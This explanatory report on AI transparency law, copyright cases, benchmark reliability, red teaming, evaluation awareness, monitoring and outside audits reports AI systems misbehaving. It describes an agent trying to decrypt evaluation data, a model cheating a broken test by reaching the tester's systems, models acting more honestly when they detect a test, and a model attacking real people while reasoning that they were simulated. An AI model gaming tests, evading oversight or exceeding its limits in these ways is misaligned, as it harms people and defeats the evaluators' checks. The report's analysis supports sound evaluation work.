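These grades are one research group's reading of the law, and the EU's AI Office may be more lenient. Some of the 46 gaps may also be legitimate. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna has a summary and GPT-5.6 Sol has none, which could be lawful if the two are versions of one model. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity,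 but the Commission did not say which companies received them (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

#### California and China

California's law requires developers to answer about a dozen questions about their datasets, including whether they contain personal information or copyrighted works, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and when it was collected. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", so a company can answer most of the questions in general terms without naming any websites. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it forces developers to give away trade secrets.

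China's standard limits how much illegal or harmful material training data can contain. Before collecting from a source, a developer must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. The finished dataset must then pass two more checks. People inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable, and software inspects at least 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must be acceptable.

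Neither the EU nor California sets pass marks like these for data quality. A sample of 4,000 items is reasonable for estimating how widespread a common problem is. If 96% of the sample passes, the true share is very likely within about 0.6 percentage points of that. But the sample is poor at detecting rare problems. In a dataset of a billion documents, a 96% pass rate still leaves 40 million unacceptable ones, and the sample would have only about a 0.1% chance of including any of 250 poisoned documents. The Chinese standard also has a different purpose from the European template. It lists discrimination and violations of personal rights as unacceptable content, but the list starts with political content that the Chinese state forbids, so a dataset could pass because its developer had removed accurate reporting about the government.

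### Why do developers keep their data secret?

The broadest measure of openness is a yearly index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Thirty-four of the questions concern how a company builds its model, and 20 of those are about data. IBM satisfied all 34, but companies satisfied only about nine on average. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied at most three, and Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none.

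The fall in the average score since 2024 looks worse than it is. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced 55 of the questions, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter, so the two averages are not fully comparable. The index also contains clearer signs of decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs published how much energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%.

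A high score doesn't guarantee that a company meets every disclosure rule. AIAL's tracker lists several IBM models as lacking an EU summary. IBM may have published the information elsewhere, but that would do little to help a photographer find it.

Companies gave Wan and colleagues reasons for not taking part. One said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of openness was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, which is hard to accept because the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell to businesses.

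Developers told GAO that they withhold details about their training data because it is proprietary. This is a serious argument for withholding which sources a developer mixes, in what proportions, and how it filters them, since these choices can greatly affect a model's quality and a competitor could copy them. It's a much weaker reason for not naming the websites, since any site owner with access to server logs can already see which crawlers visit. There is also a security argument, because an attacker could use a precise list of sources to choose where to plant poisoned text.

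Another reason developers disclose little is the risk of lawsuits. A developer that lists a pirated book collection among its sources gives plaintiffs evidence to use against it. In August 2026 AIAL found that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

### Is it lawful to train on copyrighted works?

American courts have not agreed on the main question, whether training a model on copyrighted work counts as fair use. Fair use allows some copying without permission, depending on factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original.

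In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's use of books for training was fair because the result was so different from the books. But he did not extend this ruling to the millions of pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that in many circumstances such training would be illegal.

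Anthropic settled the piracy claims against it for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). It gives developers a strong reason to buy the books they use, but it sets no precedent on whether training itself is lawful.

On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled that ROSS Intelligence did not make fair use of case summaries from the legal database Westlaw when it used them to train a competing search tool. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the decision doesn't settle the question for language models. But it suggests that a developer has a weaker fair use defence when its product competes directly with the works it copied, as a chatbot that summarises the news might compete with a newspaper.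 The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, which could test that argument, were still pending in November 2026.

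## How far can tests of a model be trusted?

Developers disclose so little about their training data that outsiders have to judge a model mostly by testing it. GAO warned in 2024 that test results can be hard to interpret because evaluation lacks common standards, and that test questions can end up in training data. The leading models now get similar scores on the five benchmarks GAO listed as examples.

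| Benchmark | Contents | What leading models score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | About 89% by June 2024 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 6.9% for GPT-2 in 2021; 99.2% for OpenAI's o3 on a selection of 500 problems |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | About 96% by June 2024 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 38.8% for GPT-4 in 2023; 87.7% for Grok 4 in 2025, on the "Diamond" selection |
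| HumanEval | 164 short programming tasks in Python | About 92% by June 2024 |

Anthropic reported the June 2024 figures for its own model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its scores on two of the benchmarks left little room for improvement four months before GAO published its assessment. The figures for MATH and GPQA come from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 text benchmarks that includes all five.

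### When does a benchmark stop separating models?

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when chance could explain the differences between the best models and their scores are near the highest anyone has observed. To measure this, they take the best score $s_1$, the fifth-best score $s_5$ and the number of questions $n$, and calculate

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad S = e^{-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2}$$

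The saturation index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores is small compared with the uncertainty of that gap, SE. On the 500 MATH problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. This gap of 1.0 percentage point has an uncertainty of 3.4 points, which gives an index of 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation.

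That count depends on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to divide by the square root of $n$, where the standard formula divides by $n$. They did this so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results, but it makes scores look less certain than they are. With the standard formula, the index for the MATH problems drops from 0.92 to about 0.14, which would count as low saturation. Only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class when the researchers made this change, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed. The broader conclusion still holds for MATH, because the gap between first and fifth place is small enough to be chance even by the standard formula.

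Saturation can be good when it means models have mastered a task, but it can also occur well below a perfect score. The best models on LiveBench, for example, clustered around 79%, even though its makers regularly replace the questions. Benchmarks over five years old were saturated somewhat more often than those under two (55% against 43%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The study found no sign that keeping test questions private prevents saturation, but the evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Keeping questions private still protects a benchmark from leaks, but a model that has really improved will reach the top of a private test too.

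### How do test questions leak?

Most benchmarks are public, and people copy their questions and answers into code repositories, papers and forums, where web crawlers collect them. Researchers who paste test questions into a consumer chatbot may also be giving them to its developer. Akhtar and colleagues cite one analysis that found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark items, and another in which GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of test questions with suspicious accuracy.

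Suppose a model would solve a share $a$ of fresh questions, but has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of the benchmark. Its score will be

$$c + (1-c)\,a$$

If a model can solve 60% of new questions and has memorized the answers to a quarter of the benchmark that leaked into its training data, it will score 70%. An outsider can't tell how much of that score comes from memory, because membership inference, which tries to detect whether a text was in the training data, is too unreliable. A better check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the score drops. Developers can also delete test questions from their training data, but a search for exact copies will miss translations and rewordings.

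An agent with web access can look for a test's answers online, even if it hasn't memorised them. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did this on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and tried to decrypt the evaluation data instead of solving the problems.

A benchmark can have faulty questions as well as leaked ones. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, after finding that many of the tasks models failed had checks that rejected correct solutions. The remaining differences between models' scores increasingly reflected how much of the relevant code they had seen in training.

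NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation avoids leaks of test data by using data that developers have not seen. Defense One (2026) reports that it will begin with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. For now, then, it won't help anyone compare how often chatbots invent facts.

### What does a clean result prove?

Even a secret and well-made test covers only a sample of what a model might do. Suppose a developer runs 300 independent trials of a medical helpline and sees no failures. By the $3/n$ rule from the section on reliability, the developer can be 95% confident only that the helpline fails less than about 1% of the time. If the helpline answers a million requests a day, that limit allows up to about 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about three million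 trials with no failures.

In practice, 300 trials often prove less than this:

- **Similar questions.** If the developer wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each ten times, and the wording makes no difference, there are really only 30 independent trials. The limit rises to nearly 10%.
- **Missed failures.** A grader, human or automated, that notices only half of all failures doubles the limit to 2%.
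- **Repeated attempts.** A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials unscathed. A developer that tests 20 such versions has a 63% chance that at least one of them will, and may then publish that result alone.

A test can also understate a model's failure rate if it includes too few difficult questions. For example, if a model fails on 0.1% of routine requests and 4% of difficult ones, its failure rate will be about 0.3% on a test where 5% of the questions are difficult. If 30% of real requests are difficult, its failure rate in use will be about 1.3%, more than four times as high. Real users also make typing errors, attach badly scanned documents and return to a subject after 40 messages, and test writers seldom include enough of these cases.

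Statistical methods can deal with part of the problem. In NIST AI 800-3, CAISI distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger pool of questions they represent. It applied a statistical model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and estimated how difficult each question was and where the uncertainty in the scores came from. This gives a more realistic margin of error for questions of the same kind, but a hospital can't use it to predict how the model will handle questions that nobody thought to put in the pool.

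A low score can mislead too. The AISI once set up a cybersecurity test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve, so a score of zero would have reflected the institute's mistake. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A working test might not have exposed this behaviour.

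### What can red teaming show?

Red teamers choose the inputs most likely to make a model fail, so their success rate is a poor estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use. The calculation above doesn't apply to their failed attacks either. Three hundred failed attacks do not show that fewer than 1% of attacks would succeed, because the next attacker will not pick attacks at random from the same collection.

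Testers can prove that a model has a flaw with one successful attack, but they cannot prove that no flaws remain, because they can try only a minute fraction of the possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

What testers find depends on their time, skill and access. A tester who can see which filter blocked a prompt, or switch the filters off one at a time, will learn more in the same time than one who sees only refusals. A report that says "experts found no universal jailbreak" therefore means little unless it also says how many experts took part, how long they worked and what access they had.

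Even a good measure of the effort needed to jailbreak a model is easy to over-interpret. The first expert to find a jailbreak may need seven hours, as in the UK institute's biology test, but anyone who gets the finished method may need only minutes.

Two independent teams can give a rough idea of what remains. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. In the same way, if one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and five appear on both lists, the estimated total is

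$$\frac{20 \times 15}{5} = 60$$

Together the teams have found 30 flaws, so about 30 remain. That estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. But it is more informative than a single list of problems all marked "fixed".

### What if a model recognises the test?

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) raises the concern that a model that recognizes a safety test might deliberately underperform or behave better than it would in real use.

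*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and colleagues, was an early measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83 and people reached 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the result doesn't show that models think about this unprompted.

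Newer models sometimes say, without being asked, that they might be in a test. In Anthropic's audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this 10–15% of the time, up from 1–3% for earlier models, according to the LessWrong post. The company Apollo Research saw so much of this in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted its tests could reveal much about the model's intentions without substantial further work.

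UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and one that always considers it might behave the same whether or not it is being tested.

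#### Does it change what the model does?

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that developers report how often models suspect a test but not what difference it makes. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its audits and judged that, in 43% of transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Neither number shows whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

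Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested by running the same task with and without that information. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one sentence to the prompt, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single artificial task, and its author calls it very tentative, but the large drop suggests that benchmarks of cheating could make some new models look more honest than they are.

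Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. When Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people during a UK cybersecurity test in July 2026, it often reasoned that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model's reasons for believing this were invalid. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

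#### Which results does this weaken?

Tests of factual recall are least affected by a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that has never learned a councillor's birthday can't produce it just because it detects a quiz. It could deliberately answer badly, but then the test would understate its ability. Tests of how often a model guesses are less reliable, since it might answer "I don't know" more often when a prompt looks like a test.

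Tests of bias are easier to recognise. Even a person would recognise two CVs that differ only in the name as a fairness test, although most audits show the model only one CV at a time. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps when they added realistic details, as one would expect if models behave better in obvious tests. But those details included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, which could also explain the larger gaps.

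An attack that succeeds in a test still shows a weakness in the model, and so does extracting text from its training data. Failed attacks are harder to interpret, because a model might ignore a hostile e-mail when the office in the test looks fake but obey the same e-mail in a real inbox. The very low success rates of prompt injection against the newest models would therefore be more convincing with evidence that the models could not distinguish the test from ordinary work.

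Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real tasks. They can also add and remove clues that a model is being tested and measure how its behavior changes. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper, recommends that governments also press for model reasoning that people can read, real access for outside evaluators and stronger safeguards after release.

### Should evaluators test the model or the whole system?

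The United Nations panel thinks evaluators should test the deployed system, not just the model. The earlier examples support this. Filters, search tools, permissions and human reviewers' attention all change how often an error or an attack does harm, and a benchmark score for the model alone includes none of them. Testing systems is harder, though, because there are far more of them than models. One language model may underlie thousands of products, and most of the companies that sell them have no testing team.

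Official guidance still concentrates on simpler kinds of testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The institute invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which sets out voluntary practices for running automated benchmarks on language models. NAAIMES (2026), a guide to evaluation published in July, leaves out red teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, so an organisation could follow it closely and still not know what the scores mean for its own product.

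Agents need different measures. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers pointed NIST to their work on agent reliability. An average score can hide how consistent an agent is. One agent may complete the same eight of ten tasks every time, while another completes each of the ten on 80% of attempts. Both score 80%, but a user of the first can learn which two tasks to avoid.

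NIST's ARIA programme comes closer to what the UN panel wants. Its pilot tests language models under varied, realistic conditions and combines expert judgements with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Such tests cost much more than benchmarks, so evaluators can afford fewer of them.

### What does monitoring after release add?

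Monitoring a deployed system involves examining real requests, so it can find failures that no tester anticipated. NIST's 2026 report AI 800-4 is devoted to this kind of monitoring. A developer might have people read a random sample of conversations, have software flag suspicious ones, or use a second model to check an agent's actions and written reasoning.

Random samples catch common problems but often miss rare ones. If one request in 100,000 goes wrong, a service with a million requests a day will have about ten failures daily. Reviewers who read 1,000 random conversations a day have only a 1% chance of seeing one that day, and about a 26% chance over a month. They need software that picks out likely failures, but the software looks for patterns that somebody has already thought of.

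Some failures also can't be detected from a single conversation. A false date looks like a true one, and nobody can tell from one rejected CV whether the model would have accepted it under another name. To find bias, a deployer has to compare outcomes across many applicants, which may require collecting data on race or gender that it would rather not hold. Failures can also go unnoticed when a downloaded model runs on a private computer, because nobody monitors it there.

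According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new, and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. Developers who plan to make up for imperfect tests by supervising models after release therefore can't be sure that supervision will stay as effective as it is now.

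Incident databases collect failures across companies. Two of them, the non-profit AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, draw largely on news reports. Testers can use them to find kinds of harm that earlier tests missed, and can turn each case into a new test. Like the public complaints about agents, the databases can't show how common a harm is. News reports also favour dramatic cases, so the databases may include a chatbot that insulted a customer but miss a screening tool that quietly rejected qualified applicants for a year.

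### Who checks the developers' own conclusions?

Developers run most of the tests and decide which results to publish, so an outside reviewer can add a lot, though how much depends on the terms of the review.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) in October 2026. Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developer's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

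The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither and prompted only minor changes. It deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to appear. But if a review under the same terms were favourable, readers could not know whether the company had blocked less favourable ones.

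The terms have since changed. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The wider access brought a new difficulty over what METR could publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. METR was able to disclose that evidence had been removed.

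The better access also led to a substantive disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. Readers have to take much of this on trust, now from METR as well as Anthropic.

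#### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to bring in outside auditors. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It contained no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

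This could become an important check, since most of these companies have never had to let an outsider examine their safety work regularly. But a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. The companies will also hire their auditors before the control standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing which standards to audit against.

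Financial audits have some value even though companies pay their own auditors, because the law sets accounting standards and an auditor who approves false accounts can lose its licence or be sued. AI auditors have neither agreed standards nor comparable liability. Until they have both, the value of an AI audit will depend on whether its contract lets the auditor run its own tests on the deployed system, see internal incident records, and publish an unfavourable conclusion without the company's permission.
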